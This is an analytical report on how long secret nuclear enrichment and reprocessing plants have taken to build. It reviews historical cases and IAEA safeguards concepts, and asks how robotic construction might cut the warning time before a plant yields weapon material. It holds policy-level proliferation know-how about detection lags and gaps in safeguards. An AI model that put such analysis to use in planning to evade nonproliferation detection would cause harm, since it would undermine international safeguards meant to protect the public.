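# How long secret enrichment and reprocessing plants take to build and start up, and what robotic construction could change

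## What these plants are and how their timelines are measured

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, and if it cannot buy or steal any, it has to build a plant to make it. Enrichment plants produce highly enriched uranium, and reprocessing plants recover plutonium from used reactor fuel. Several states have built such plants while hiding them from other governments and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. The length of these projects limits how long other states have to find a plant and respond before it has made enough material for a bomb. Machines that build faster than people do could shorten that period. Nobody has publicly reported a secret plant built by robots, so any estimate of this effect has to rest on older secret plants, satellite pictures, official forecasts and civil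 projects that resemble parts of the job.

A clandestine plant is one that its builder tries to keep secret, while an undeclared plant is one that a state had a duty to report to the IAEA and did not, even if foreign governments know about it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) applies "undeclared" to facilities still under construction, so a state can be in breach well before it has made any material.

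### Fissile material and how states make it

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, defines fissile material as material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction of splitting atoms. For weapons, this means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The IAEA sets the threshold for highly enriched uranium at 20% of the isotope uranium-235, but what analysts call weapons-grade uranium contains more than 90%.

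Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is a heavier isotope that cannot sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. The same plant can enrich uranium to the few per cent that most power reactors need or continue to weapons-grade. This is a lasting problem for inspectors, because they cannot determine a plant's purpose from its civil label.

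Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that reactors make it by irradiating uranium. It stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. The plutonium route therefore needs a reactor as well as a reprocessing plant, and any timeline for the reprocessing plant alone assumes that used fuel is already available.

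Making this material is usually the longest part of a weapons programme. The best-known source on this point, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, called obtaining the material the "greatest single obstacle" for most countries, but it ranked obstacles by cost, resources and the risk of discovery, not by time. It estimated that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and a larger clandestine programme 10 to 50 times that.

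Secret plants have generally taken years, whereas Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, estimated that Iran would need 6 to 18 months after producing the material to turn it into a weapon, depending on how far its earlier weapons research had got. Weapon designers can also work while the plant is being built, which leaves the plant on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the shortest possible duration of the whole project. The difference in duration might be smaller for a state with no earlier weapons research, and a state that obtained ready-made material would not need a plant.

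### Five stages, and the dates that bound them

The life of a plant up to its first bomb's worth of material divides into five stages.

| Stage | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and design | A government commits to the plant and engineers draw it up | Work begins on the site |
| Civil works | Crews excavate, lay foundations and put up the structure | External completion: the building looks finished from outside |
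| Fit-out | Crews install equipment and services inside | The equipment is in place and connected |
| Commissioning | Operators test the plant and correct faults | The plant runs reliably |
| Accumulation | The plant produces material | It has made enough for one weapon |

The IAEA's safety guide on nuclear construction divides the sequence differently. Its definition of "construction" covers manufacturing components, carrying out civil works, installing equipment and performing the associated tests. According to the guide, stages may overlap and definitions vary between organisations and states. An engineer who calls a plant "built" may therefore mean that fit-out is finished, while an analyst looking at a satellite image may mean that the exterior is complete.

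The IAEA's *Commissioning of fuel cycle facilities* defines commissioning as making installed systems operational and verifying that they match the design and perform as required. The IAEA construction guide calls for careful building because commissioning cannot test every aspect of a design. Defects from hasty work can therefore go unnoticed until the plant is running.

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, shows how far apart these milestones can be. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), a report by the IAEA's director general to the agency's governing board, describes the plant as "at an advanced stage of construction" when inspectors first visited in October 2009. Yet it held no centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and much of the equipment in place was unconnected. Iran did not expect to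 operate the plant until 2011.

Fordow also shows how much a measured timeline depends on the starting date. Iran told the IAEA that construction began in the second half of 2007. The IAEA replied that commercial satellite images showed building work at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onwards. The planned opening in 2011 was about four years after Iran's date, five after work resumed and nine after the first digging. Iran said the site was one of several emergency shelters it had already built for various organisations, and that its atomic energy agency received this one only in 2007. That account is consistent with the images, since it treats the earlier digging as part of a different project.

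Later evidence counts against Iran's version. *Iran’s Nuclear Archive reveals Fordow was built originally to make weapon-grade uranium* (2019), from the Washington research institute FDD, drew on Iranian files that Israel had seized the year before. They included a photograph, which the analysts dated to 2004 or earlier, of support facilities for an enrichment plant under Iran's weapons programme of that time. If FDD's reading is right, the timeline should start in 2002. Even then, the nine calendar years cannot be counted as nine years of building, because the satellite record has a gap between 2004 and 2006.

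End dates are just as hard to define. Iran began operating its much larger plant at Natanz in February 2007. By the IAEA's count, on 2 November 2009 Iran was feeding uranium to 3,936 centrifuges there, had installed another 4,756 that it was not feeding, and was still adding more. An analyst could reasonably date the plant's completion to 2007 or to some point after 2009. Civil reactors have a convention for measuring schedules. Power Technology's *IAEA releases commissioning guidelines for nuclear power plants* quotes an IAEA official who counted from the first structural concrete to connection to the grid. That span leaves out design and site preparation, and a plant that makes fissile material has no public event comparable to grid connection.

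The legal starting point is earlier than any of these. Under a reporting rule called modified Code 3.1, a state must give the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The IAEA concluded that Iran's September 2009 notification was late under this rule even if Iran had decided to build in 2007, as it maintained.

### How much material counts, and how quickly inspectors aim to notice

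Analysts generally measure accumulation against the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot exclude the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, or about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Both figures allow for unavoidable losses in processing, and the IAEA cautions in its glossary against confusing them with critical masses, the physical minimum for a chain reaction. Because they are planning figures for inspectors, a claim that a plant makes "one weapon's worth" a year refers to this convention, not to the amount a particular bomb would need.

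The IAEA also estimates conversion times, which are how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal weapon components. These times are short because the IAEA assumes that the necessary facilities already exist, the state has rehearsed the processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are finished and tested. They also exclude final assembly. Conversion times don't contradict Crisis Group's figure of 6 to 18 months because the two measure different things.

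The IAEA derives its timeliness goals from conversion times. These goals are the target periods within which inspections should detect the diversion of a significant quantity. The current glossary, published in 2022, still ties inspection frequency to these goals, but the figures in the table's last column come from the 2001 edition it replaced.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
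|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Each goal is equal to or slightly longer than the top of the matching conversion range, so an inspector who meets it should learn of a theft at about the time the thief could have finished the metal parts. The IAEA allowed longer goals in states where it had concluded that no undeclared material or activities existed, and it has since moved to inspection plans tailored to each state. These goals and plans apply to material that inspectors already count, so even a one-month goal offers no protection at a plant they don't know about.

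### Breakout and secret production

Public debate about nuclear timelines, especially Iran's, has mostly concerned breakout, a rush to make a weapon using plants that inspectors already know about. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's deputy director-general for safeguards, defined breakout time in the usual way, as the time required to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. This roughly covers only the accumulation stage of the five-stage scheme, since the plant already exists and works.

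Even that single stage is hard to measure precisely. For the centrifuges Iran was running in early 2015, Heinonen estimated six to seven months starting from natural uranium, but three months starting from Iran's stock of low enriched uranium. Experts who agree on the starting stock still disagree about how efficiently the machines work. Crisis Group pointed out that analysts can only estimate breakout time, not calculate it.

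Production at a secret plant, which some writers call "sneak-out", needs all five stages. It takes longer from the decision onwards, but much of that time may pass unobserved. States seem to have preferred it in the past. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, counted six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities that they should have reported, and none had tried to divert declared material that inspectors were monitoring. The sample is small and leaves out any states that the agency failed to catch. Acton still offers a plausible reason for the pattern, which is that inspectors are good at monitoring declared activities but much less able to find undeclared ones.

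A state can also combine the two routes. Heinonen described a case in which a state makes low enriched uranium at a declared plant, then moves it to a smaller secret plant for the final enrichment. The secret plant's accumulation stage would be shorter because much of the enrichment work would already be done, but inspectors at the declared plant could detect the missing material.

### Warning time

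For a secret plant, the quantity that matters to other states is warning time, which runs from the discovery of the plant to its first significant quantity. With every term counted from the start of construction:

**warning time = build time + commissioning + accumulation − detection lag**

Build time covers civil works and fit-out. Detection lag is the time from the start of construction until outsiders discover the plant. Where stages overlap, as they did at Natanz, the sum counts the overlapping time only once. If the lag is as long as the other three terms together, the warning is zero because the material already exists when outsiders discover the plant. If a defector or an intercepted order reveals the project before construction starts, the lag is negative and the warning is longer than the whole construction project.

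A dispute over when construction began does not affect the warning this formula gives. Moving Fordow's start from 2007 back to 2002 adds five years to both the build time and the detection lag, so the warning is still the interval between September 2009, when Iran reported the plant, and 2011, when it planned to start running it. But if the estimate of when a plant will run reliably is off by a year, the warning is off by a year too.

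The date a plant is discovered depends on who discovers it. According to Acton, Western intelligence agencies already knew of Fordow and were preparing to expose it when Iran wrote to the IAEA. The agencies therefore had more warning than the inspectors, though only the agencies could say how much more.

Not all of the warning time is available for action. Heinonen split the time that an agreement with Iran should secure into detection time and action time, and showed how confirming a violation reduces the time left to act. If Iran tried to hide a violation at a known site, the first environmental samples would take at least two months to yield results, and a second round of sampling, along with Iran's explanations, would take at least another month. At a suspected secret site, getting access for inspectors would be a further problem.

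Under this formula, each month that a builder saves on the critical path removes a month of warning, unless discovery also comes earlier. That month is a larger share of the warning than of the schedule, because the warning covers only the time left after the lag.

### What counts as robotic construction

Robotic construction means that autonomous machines do most of the building and equipment installation. The term covers both machines already in use and a hypothetical general-purpose workforce. Driverless earthmovers, robots that lay bricks or drill ceilings, and printers that deposit concrete walls already work on building sites, but each handles one task or a narrow group of them, and people do the rest. A general-purpose robotic workforce would consist of large numbers of machines that could work around the clock and do nearly every job of a construction crew, including the pipework,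 wiring and careful fitting inside a finished shell.

Today's machines mainly affect civil works. Only the hypothetical robotic workforce could do much of the fit-out, and it could also take over some of the labour of commissioning, though the tests themselves would still have to run. Accumulation depends on the plant's capacity and the material its operators start with. Supply is a separate limit, because robots cannot shorten the wait for equipment to be delivered. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the equipment for most enrichment methods is specialised and hard to buy or build.

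## The record of secret enrichment plants

How much time robots could save depends on how earlier builders spent their time. Public evidence allows analysts to date work at seven enrichment plants that governments built wholly or partly in secret: Kahuta in Pakistan, the Y-Plant in South Africa, Pilcaniyeu in Argentina, Tarmiya in Iraq, Natanz and Fordow in Iran, and a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon in North Korea. Where analysts can date both the start (the decision to build or the first digging) and some kind of output, the time between them is mostly four to ten years. The only much shorter figure is 19 months for Yongbyon, which comes from North Korea itself and covers work inside an existing building.

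In the table, "sustained output" means regular production of uranium enriched to any level, because some of these plants made only low enriched uranium in the period covered.

| Plant | Decision | Ground-breaking | First operation | Sustained output | Discovery | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-Plant, South Africa | 1969–70 | 1970 or 1971 | Late 1974 or April 1975 (first stages); March 1977 (whole plant) | From January 1978, with a break in 1979–81 | Announced July 1970; weapons role admitted March 1993 | Ground-breaking to first highly enriched uranium: 6–7½ years |
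| Kahuta, Pakistan | 1976 | No firm date | Early 1980s, 1984 at the latest | Highly enriched uranium from 1983 or 1986 | By April 1979 | Decision to highly enriched uranium: 7 or 10 years |
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina | 1978 | No firm date | Pilot scale by November 1983 | None at full scale | Site known 1981; purpose announced November 1983 | Decision to pilot operation: about 5 years |
| Tarmiya, Iraq | About 1982 | Second half of the 1980s | 1990 | None | Mid-1991 | Decision to first operation: about 8 years |
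| Natanz, Iran | No firm date; centrifuge research from 1985 | No firm date, but before August 2002 | June 2003 (pilot plant); February 2007 (main plant) | From 2007 | August 2002 | Discovery to first operation of main plant: 4½ years |
| Fordow, Iran | 2007, or 2004 at the latest | 2002, 2006 or second half of 2007 | December 2011 | From 2012 | September 2009 | Ground-breaking to first operation: 4–10 years |
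| Yongbyon hall, North Korea | No public date | April 2009 | By November 2010 | Unverified in 2010 | November 2010 | Start of work to first operation: 19 months |

### The Y-Plant and Kahuta

Only South Africa's Y-Plant has dates for every step from construction to a weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium. Most come from Waldo Stumpf, who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. According to Stumpf (1995), promising laboratory results in 1969 led the government to approve a pilot plant. Construction began in 1971, operators commissioned the first stages by the end of 1974, and the whole plant was running in March 1977. They withdrew the first highly enriched uranium in January 1978.

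Other sources put the start of construction earlier. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive dates it to late 1970. South African History Online reports that Prime Minister John Vorster told parliament on 20 July 1970 that a pilot plant was already under construction, although Stumpf's version of the same speech reads more like the announcement of a plan. The start-up date is also uncertain by a few months. *CNS Resources on South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) notes that Vorster gave it as 5 April 1975.

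The date when the Y-Plant passed one significant quantity can only be estimated. According to Barletta and Ellington's chronology, South Africa supplied its second nuclear device with about 55 kg of uranium enriched to 80% in November 1979. That uranium contained roughly 44 kg of uranium-235, well above the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as one significant quantity. An accident had stopped the plant in August 1979, so operators must have withdrawn all of the uranium in the 19 months after January 1978. At an even rate, they would have passed 25 kg of uranium-235 in about 11 months, near the end of 1978. The plant would then have taken between seven and eight and a half years from ground-breaking to its first significant quantity.

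South Africa hid its enrichment plant's military role, which President F. W. de Klerk admitted in March 1993, but not the building itself. It was not obliged to declare the plant until it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Building in the open was probably easier than it would be for a government hiding the whole project. Foreign governments got a strong hint of the plant's purpose on 30 July 1977, when a Soviet satellite found South Africa's nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, six months before the plant produced its first highly enriched uranium.

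Kahuta's dates are much less certain. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives 31 July 1976 as the day the metallurgist A. Q. Khan founded the laboratory that built the plant. But Khan says in *The road to Pakistan’s uranium enrichment* that he came to Pakistan on holiday in December 1976, agreed to stay, and spent six frustrating months under the country's atomic energy commission before the project became independent. The two accounts are consistent if Khan misremembered the year and arrived in December 1975, since six months later would be the middle of 1976.

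The end date matters more, and estimates of it span about five years. Khan wrote that the plant was producing weapons-grade uranium by 1983. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) reports that he announced only low enriched uranium in 1984, and that US intelligence dated the first highly enriched uranium to 1986. Indian intelligence believed that Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for one or two weapons by 1981–82. Other observers consider that much too early, and Nuclear Weapon Archive suggests that news of Pakistan's test shafts may have influenced the estimate.

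Khan had reasons to give a date that was too late or too early. In 1984 Pakistan was denying any military purpose, so a modest public claim was useful. Later, an early date gave his laboratory more credit for the bomb. The US estimate doesn't have either problem, but an outside agency may learn of a success some time after it happens. Seven to ten years from the decision is a fair range, and there is no firm date for the start of construction that would narrow it.

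Foreign governments knew about Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta years before it produced weapons-grade uranium, but they did not stop it. The United States cut off aid over the plant in April 1979, at least four years before the earliest date Khan claimed for weapons-grade output. By the early 1980s, according to the Washington Institute, foreign intelligence had thoroughly penetrated Pakistan's overseas purchasing network, while the country's military ruler was still assuring US officials of its innocence.

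### Pilcaniyeu

Argentina is the clearest example of a builder announcing success well before its main plant worked. On 18 November 1983, the head of its atomic energy commission, Carlos Castro Madero, revealed that the country had enriched uranium at pilot scale. He said the decision to pursue enrichment was made in 1978, after the United States had cut off Argentina's supply of enriched uranium. He expected a larger plant at Pilcaniyeu to be complete in 1985.

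The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983), written two weeks after the announcement, called it a surprise and reported no earlier indication that Argentina was seriously considering such a plant. Yet the CIA's *Argentina* (1985), a secret assessment since declassified, noted that a "secret nuclear facility" at Pilcaniyeu had been known about since 1981. Most likely, US officials knew that something was being hidden there but didn't know what it was. In estimates of warning time, such a site counts as only partly discovered. Brazil, Argentina's regional rival, learned of the plant slightly earlier than everyone else, because President Bignone wrote to his Brazilian counterpart before the press conference.

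Later histories disagree about what ran at Pilcaniyeu and for how long. World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation* says the plant operated from 1983 to 1989. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Argentina inaugurates its Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant (again)* (2015) says it was built in the late 1970s and shut down in 1996. That construction date is hard to reconcile with a decision in 1978 and a plant still under construction in 1985. Deluchi's *Un diablo en Pilcaniyeu* (2022), a review of a memoir by the project veteran Eduardo Santos, distinguishes the pilot plant from the industrial plant and reports that the team never put the industrial one into operation. Some of the disagreement may arise because writers use one name for both plants.

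The CIA found no evidence of a weapons programme in Argentina. Pilcaniyeu therefore provides some evidence of how long secret construction takes, but no date for producing a significant quantity.

### Natanz

Iran built Natanz partly in secret and finished it under inspection. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones* (2025), Iran began its centrifuge programme in 1985, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Natanz in August 2002. The head of the IAEA visited in February 2003 and found Iran building a pilot plant for 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant for more than 50,000. Iran first fed uranium into a centrifuge at the pilot plant on 25 June 2003, ten months after the site was revealed, and began feeding uranium into the main plant in February 2007.

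None of these sources gives a date for the first digging at Natanz, so its total construction time is unknown. Iran reported enriching uranium to 4.8% at the main plant by May 2007, well below weapons grade. In September 2009, about two and a half years after the main plant started, the United States judged that Iran had, or very nearly had, enough low enriched uranium for one weapon if it enriched the material further.

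### Fordow's disputed start

Iran revealed its second plant, Fordow, to the IAEA in a letter of 21 September 2009 and began enriching uranium there on 14 December 2011. The date enrichment began is well established, but sources give four different starting dates for the project.

Iran says construction of the Fordow enrichment plant began in the second half of 2007, while the United States says it began in 2006, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, compared satellite images and placed the start between 10 June 2006 and 17 June 2007. Another possible start date is 2002, the year of the earliest digging in the IAEA's images.

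| Start of construction | Source of the date | Start to exposure in September 2009 | Start to first enrichment in December 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2007 | Iran | 1.7–2.2 years | 4–4½ years |
| June 2006 to June 2007 | Institute for Science and International Security | 2.3–3.3 years | 4½–5½ years |
| 2006 | United States | 2.7–3.7 years | 5–6 years |
| 2002 | IAEA images, read with the seized files | 6.7–7.7 years | 9–10 years |

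Using the American start date instead of Iran's adds between six months and two years to the construction time. The satellite comparison narrowly favours the American date, because the latest start it allows is two weeks before the earliest date that fits Iran's claim. The larger question is whether to count the first digging. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023) gives the start as 2006 or 2007, but it also describes Fordow as under construction when Iran halted its organised weapons programme in late 2003.

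Five to six years is the most useful figure for judging how fast a builder can work, because it leaves out the gap in the satellite record. The 2002 date is more relevant to how long a state can keep a site hidden. Whichever start date is right, just under 27 months passed between the public exposure and the first enrichment.

The exposure may have added some of those months. Iran changed the plant's declared purpose while fitting it out, and in June 2011 told the IAEA that it would enrich to 20% there. The IAEA's governing board had also urged Iran to stop building. Iran still opened the plant in the year it had forecast in 2009, so any delay was probably short.

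### Tarmiya and Yongbyon

Iraq turned to enrichment after Israel bombed its research reactor in 1981. It built a large plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, but only a few of the planned machines were running in 1990. Bombing in the Gulf War, which began for other reasons, ended the work in January 1991, before the plant had made anything close to a significant quantity. Inspectors identified Tarmiya as an enrichment plant only in mid-1991, after the war. The detection lag in the warning formula was therefore longer than the plant's working life.

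North Korea, by contrast, chose when to reveal its enrichment hall. In November 2010, officials at Yongbyon showed it to American visitors, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The officials said that work had started in April 2009 and had just finished, and that the hall's 2,000 centrifuges were running. The visitors saw the machines but could not confirm that they were enriching uranium.

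The claimed start is plausible, because IAEA inspectors had been at Yongbyon until April 2009. However, the hall was in an older building, so most of the civil works were already complete. The 19 months also exclude the time North Korea needed to make or buy the centrifuges and learn to run them, which it had probably done elsewhere.

### Where the time went

None of the public histories includes a full schedule, so nobody can divide these years precisely among causes. But the histories include enough dated events to separate the large delays from the small ones.

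Civil works take up less of the time than a plant's exterior suggests. By August 1985, the exteriors of the two large enrichment buildings at Pilcaniyeu were complete. The CIA called Argentina's plan to start production in 1986 very optimistic and did not expect full operation before 1987–88, two to three years after the exteriors were finished. The industrial plant never ran. Fordow began enriching uranium nearly 26 months after inspectors found that it had no centrifuges yet. Robots that only dug and poured concrete would have done little to shorten either period.

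Imported parts clearly mattered, but few sources measure how much delay they caused. Castro Madero's public remarks indicated that Argentina had imported at least some equipment. Khan said that Western countries embargoed even harmless goods and that his team switched to making equipment in Pakistan. He credited the project's speed to starting research, purchasing and plant design at the same time, with staff working 16 to 18 hours a day. Khan was praising his own project, but robots working around the clock would save less time for a team that already works such hours and overlaps its stages. Iran's case suggests how long foreign supply can take. Iran received its first offer from Khan's network in 1987 and about 500 dismantled centrifuges in 1994–95, but it did not feed uranium into a centrifuge at Natanz until 2003.

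Faults and slow starts delayed production by years at the two plants that supplied weapons material. The whole Y-Plant began running in March 1977, but operators could not withdraw highly enriched uranium for another ten months because the process needed that long to settle into its full range of enrichment. More construction labour could not have shortened the wait. In August 1979, an uncontrolled chemical reaction inside the equipment shut the plant down. It restarted in April 1980 but produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981, 23 months after the accident. Had the accident happened two years earlier, South Africa might not have had its first significant quantity until the 1980s. Kahuta also had serious start-up problems, according to FAS, and on the American dating it first produced highly enriched uranium about two years after it began operating.

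The longest interruption with known dates was political. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in November 2003, when it was finishing a group of 164 centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant. It began feeding uranium into centrifuges again in February 2006 and was testing the full group by March. The suspension accounts for about 27 of the 33 months between the first centrifuge test and the first test of the full group. During the suspension, Iran continued some centrifuge manufacturing and processed uranium at another site for part of the period. In Argentina, an elected government that had campaigned against nuclear weapons research took office in December 1983, and the CIA expected tighter budgets to slow the programme.

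Sabotage is the hardest cause to measure. Researchers later attributed centrifuge failures at Natanz to Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked the equipment controlling the machines' motors. Between June and November 2009, the number of centrifuges that Iran was feeding with uranium fell from 4,920 to 3,936, and in November 2010 Iran briefly stopped all enrichment at the main plant. The plant's output still grew. Based on the IAEA inventories that Iran Watch lists, it made about 970 kg of low enriched material in the year to November 2009, 1,330 kg in the following 11 months and 1,740 kg in the year after that. Iran might have produced more without the worm, but the interruption was much smaller than the one diplomacy had achieved.

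### Whether second plants went faster

Of the four countries that allow a rough test, only North Korea offers much evidence that a government builds its second plant faster than its first. The second ought to go faster because the government already has trained people and a working design.

South Africa followed the Y-Plant with a much larger plant to make fuel for its Koeberg power station. According to Stumpf, construction ran from the later 1970s into the early 1980s, commissioning began in 1984, and the plant reached full production in 1988. Going from the start of commissioning to full production took about four years, compared with a little over two for the Y-Plant. The second plant's size is one likely reason. The construction periods can't be compared properly without a ground-breaking date.

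Iran had the stronger advantage at Fordow. By the time work there resumed in 2006, it was already running the same type of centrifuge at Natanz, and it later started Fordow on uranium that Natanz had partly enriched. The plant still took four to six years, depending on whether Iranian or American dates are used. Iran also didn't fill Fordow with centrifuges any faster. At the main Natanz plant, it went from 328 installed centrifuges in February 2007 to 2,952 in operation that November. At Fordow, 11 months after the first enrichment, it had installed 2,784 but was running only 696. Iran may have chosen not to run the rest, since its production of 20% enriched uranium was under negotiation at the time.

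Argentina went from decision to a working pilot plant in about five years, then failed to bring the industrial plant into operation. When it resumed work at Pilcaniyeu decades later, it did so openly, on an existing site and with its own technology. Work on the restart began in 2010, and World Nuclear News reported an expected opening in September 2011. The International Panel on Fissile Materials dates the announced start of operations to February 2015.

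Yongbyon may be the exception. Analysts have since identified a suspected enrichment site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, that appears to be older than the Yongbyon hall. If they are right, an experienced team spent the 19 months moving proven machines into a ready building, which is about the most favourable case possible.

Earlier experience does save research time. Iran took 18 years to get from starting its centrifuge programme to feeding the first machine at Natanz, and it did not have to repeat that research for Fordow. Second plants are therefore much faster when the research is counted, but these cases show no clear reduction in the time from ground-breaking to operation, which is the part robots would affect most.

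### What the sample leaves out

Seven plants in six countries are too few for a meaningful average. The plants also used several different enrichment methods, and their builders had different goals, from a bomb to reactor fuel. The list doesn't cover construction in North Korea and Iran since 2024.

The table omits plants that nobody has found. Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the basic centrifuge is now within the technical reach of many developing countries and that secret programmes using it are very hard to detect. These omissions could bias the recorded durations in either direction. A slow project gives outsiders more years to notice it, so slow projects may be overrepresented among the known cases. But a state that quietly gave up after ten years of failure would also be missing from the table, and its absence would make secret construction look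 quicker and more reliable than it is.

Many of the dates also come from the people who built the plants. The strongest check on any of them was in South Africa, where the IAEA found the Y-Plant's operating records insufficient in 1992 and asked for more. A year later, it found it reasonable to conclude that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have made. That check did not establish when construction began. Neither Khan's date for weapons-grade uranium nor North Korea's 19 months, the shortest time in the table, has had a comparable public check.

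## The record of secret and uninspected reprocessing plants

The public record is thinner for reprocessing plants than for enrichment plants. Analysts can date parts of four secret or uninspected projects: the underground plant at Dimona in Israel, the Radiochemical Laboratory at Yongbyon in North Korea, New Labs in Pakistan, and a laboratory that Taiwan began and had to abandon. India's openly built plant at Trombay offers a comparison. Where dates exist, builders took roughly two to eight years to get from the first site work to a plant that could separate plutonium. But New Labs stood idle for about 16 years after it was finished because Pakistan had no used reactor fuel it could process there.

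The table follows the same stages as the one for enrichment. "First operation" means trial runs or the first separation of plutonium.

| Plant | Decision | Ground-breaking | First operation | Sustained output | Discovery | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel | 1957 | Early 1958 (whole site) | Late 1965 | From 1966, or 1968 at the latest | Late 1960 (site); 1986 (plant made public) | Ground-breaking to first operation: 7½–8 years |
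| Radiochemical Laboratory, North Korea | No public date | 1985 or about 1987 | 1989, by South Korea's account | Unverified | No firm date; inspectors inside by May 1992 | Ground-breaking to first operation: about 2 or 4 years |
| New Labs, Pakistan | No firm date | About 1978 | 1998 or later, though complete about 1982 | No firm date | No firm date | Ground-breaking to completion: about 4 years |
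| Taiwan's laboratory | No public date | 1987 | None | None | By 1988 | Stopped after about a year |
| Trombay, India | No firm date | No firm date | 1964 or 1966 | No firm date | Never secret | Reactor start to first operation: about 4 or 6 years |

### Dimona

Israel and France planned the Dimona reactor and its reprocessing plant together. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former senior official of France's atomic energy commission, recalled in *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt by Avner Cohen* (1993) that the two sides negotiated both after a meeting in September 1956. They reached a secret agreement in 1957, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Israel's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997) dates the reactor's ground-breaking to early 1958. Nobody has published a separate date for the reprocessing plant, so it may have taken less time to build than the table suggests.

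*Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (Jewish Virtual Library, 2020) cites French sources saying that the contractors finished the Dimona reprocessing plant, the last part of the complex, around 1965 after some delays. The first trial runs took place in late 1965. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) dates the start of plutonium production to 1966 and the assembly of two or three nuclear devices to just before the June 1967 war.

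*Israel Plutonium Production*, by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, says only that Israel had enough plutonium for one bomb by 1968. The 1967 date deserves more weight because it comes from a participant, whose testimony appeared in 2017. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, later reported how much plutonium Israeli bombs contained. If each device held that amount, two of them would have contained just over one significant quantity, and Israel would have reached that threshold a little over nine years after breaking ground.

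Politics may have added to those years. In 1960 President Charles de Gaulle ended the French government's part in the project, and Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that work on the reprocessing plant then stopped until 1962. Jewish Virtual Library describes no such break and reports that Saint-Gobain, the French company building the plant under a separate contract, went on fulfilling it. In Cohen's *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (1993), another retired French official said he had heard that on the day a French contractor dismissed its staff on orders from Paris, the Israelis set up a new company and rehired them all. This account is second-hand, but together with the Saint-Gobain contract it makes a two-year halt doubtful.

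The date of the plant's discovery depends on what counts as discovery. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, American intelligence knew of the project before the end of 1958, while Cohen and Burr, who worked from declassified documents, put the discovery in the last months of 1960. The National Security Archive at George Washington University recounts that in September 1960 the American ambassador flew past the site in a helicopter, and his Israeli host told him it was a textile plant.

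On 2 December 1960, a committee of American intelligence agencies reported that Israel was building a large reactor and a plant to separate plutonium. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call this the only known American intelligence report to state this correctly and unequivocally. Later estimates treated the reprocessing plant as a decision Israel had not yet made. Burr and Cohen can't explain the change, but they suggest that very few officials may have seen the 1960 report.

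American scientists visited Dimona eight or nine times between 1961 and 1969 and never learned of the reprocessing plant there. The US government expected to notice if Israel decided to build one, and three agencies estimated in a joint 1964 report that construction would take about two years. By then the plant was nearly finished, so officials did not have the two years of warning they were counting on.

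In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that the plant was complete or almost complete. The next visiting team, in April, reported that no such plant existed or was under construction. Israel assembled its first devices about four months after the embassy received its warning, and about six and a half years after the United States received the report of December 1960.

### Yongbyon's Radiochemical Laboratory

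North Korea built its plant with much less visible foreign help. The IAEA describes an earlier, Soviet-assisted phase of the country's nuclear programme and a second, home-grown phase that began in 1979, when work started on a small reactor at Yongbyon. The reactor was running by 1986. Construction of the reprocessing plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory, began around 1987.

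South Korea's *2020 Defence White Paper* (Ministry of National Defense, 2020) says construction of the laboratory began in 1985 and the laboratory was fully active in 1989, about four years later. Combining the 1989 date with the IAEA's start date gives only two years, which would make this the fastest plant in the table. The two-year figure is weak, however, because the two organisations may have meant different things by the start of construction. Neither gives a date for the first separation of plutonium.

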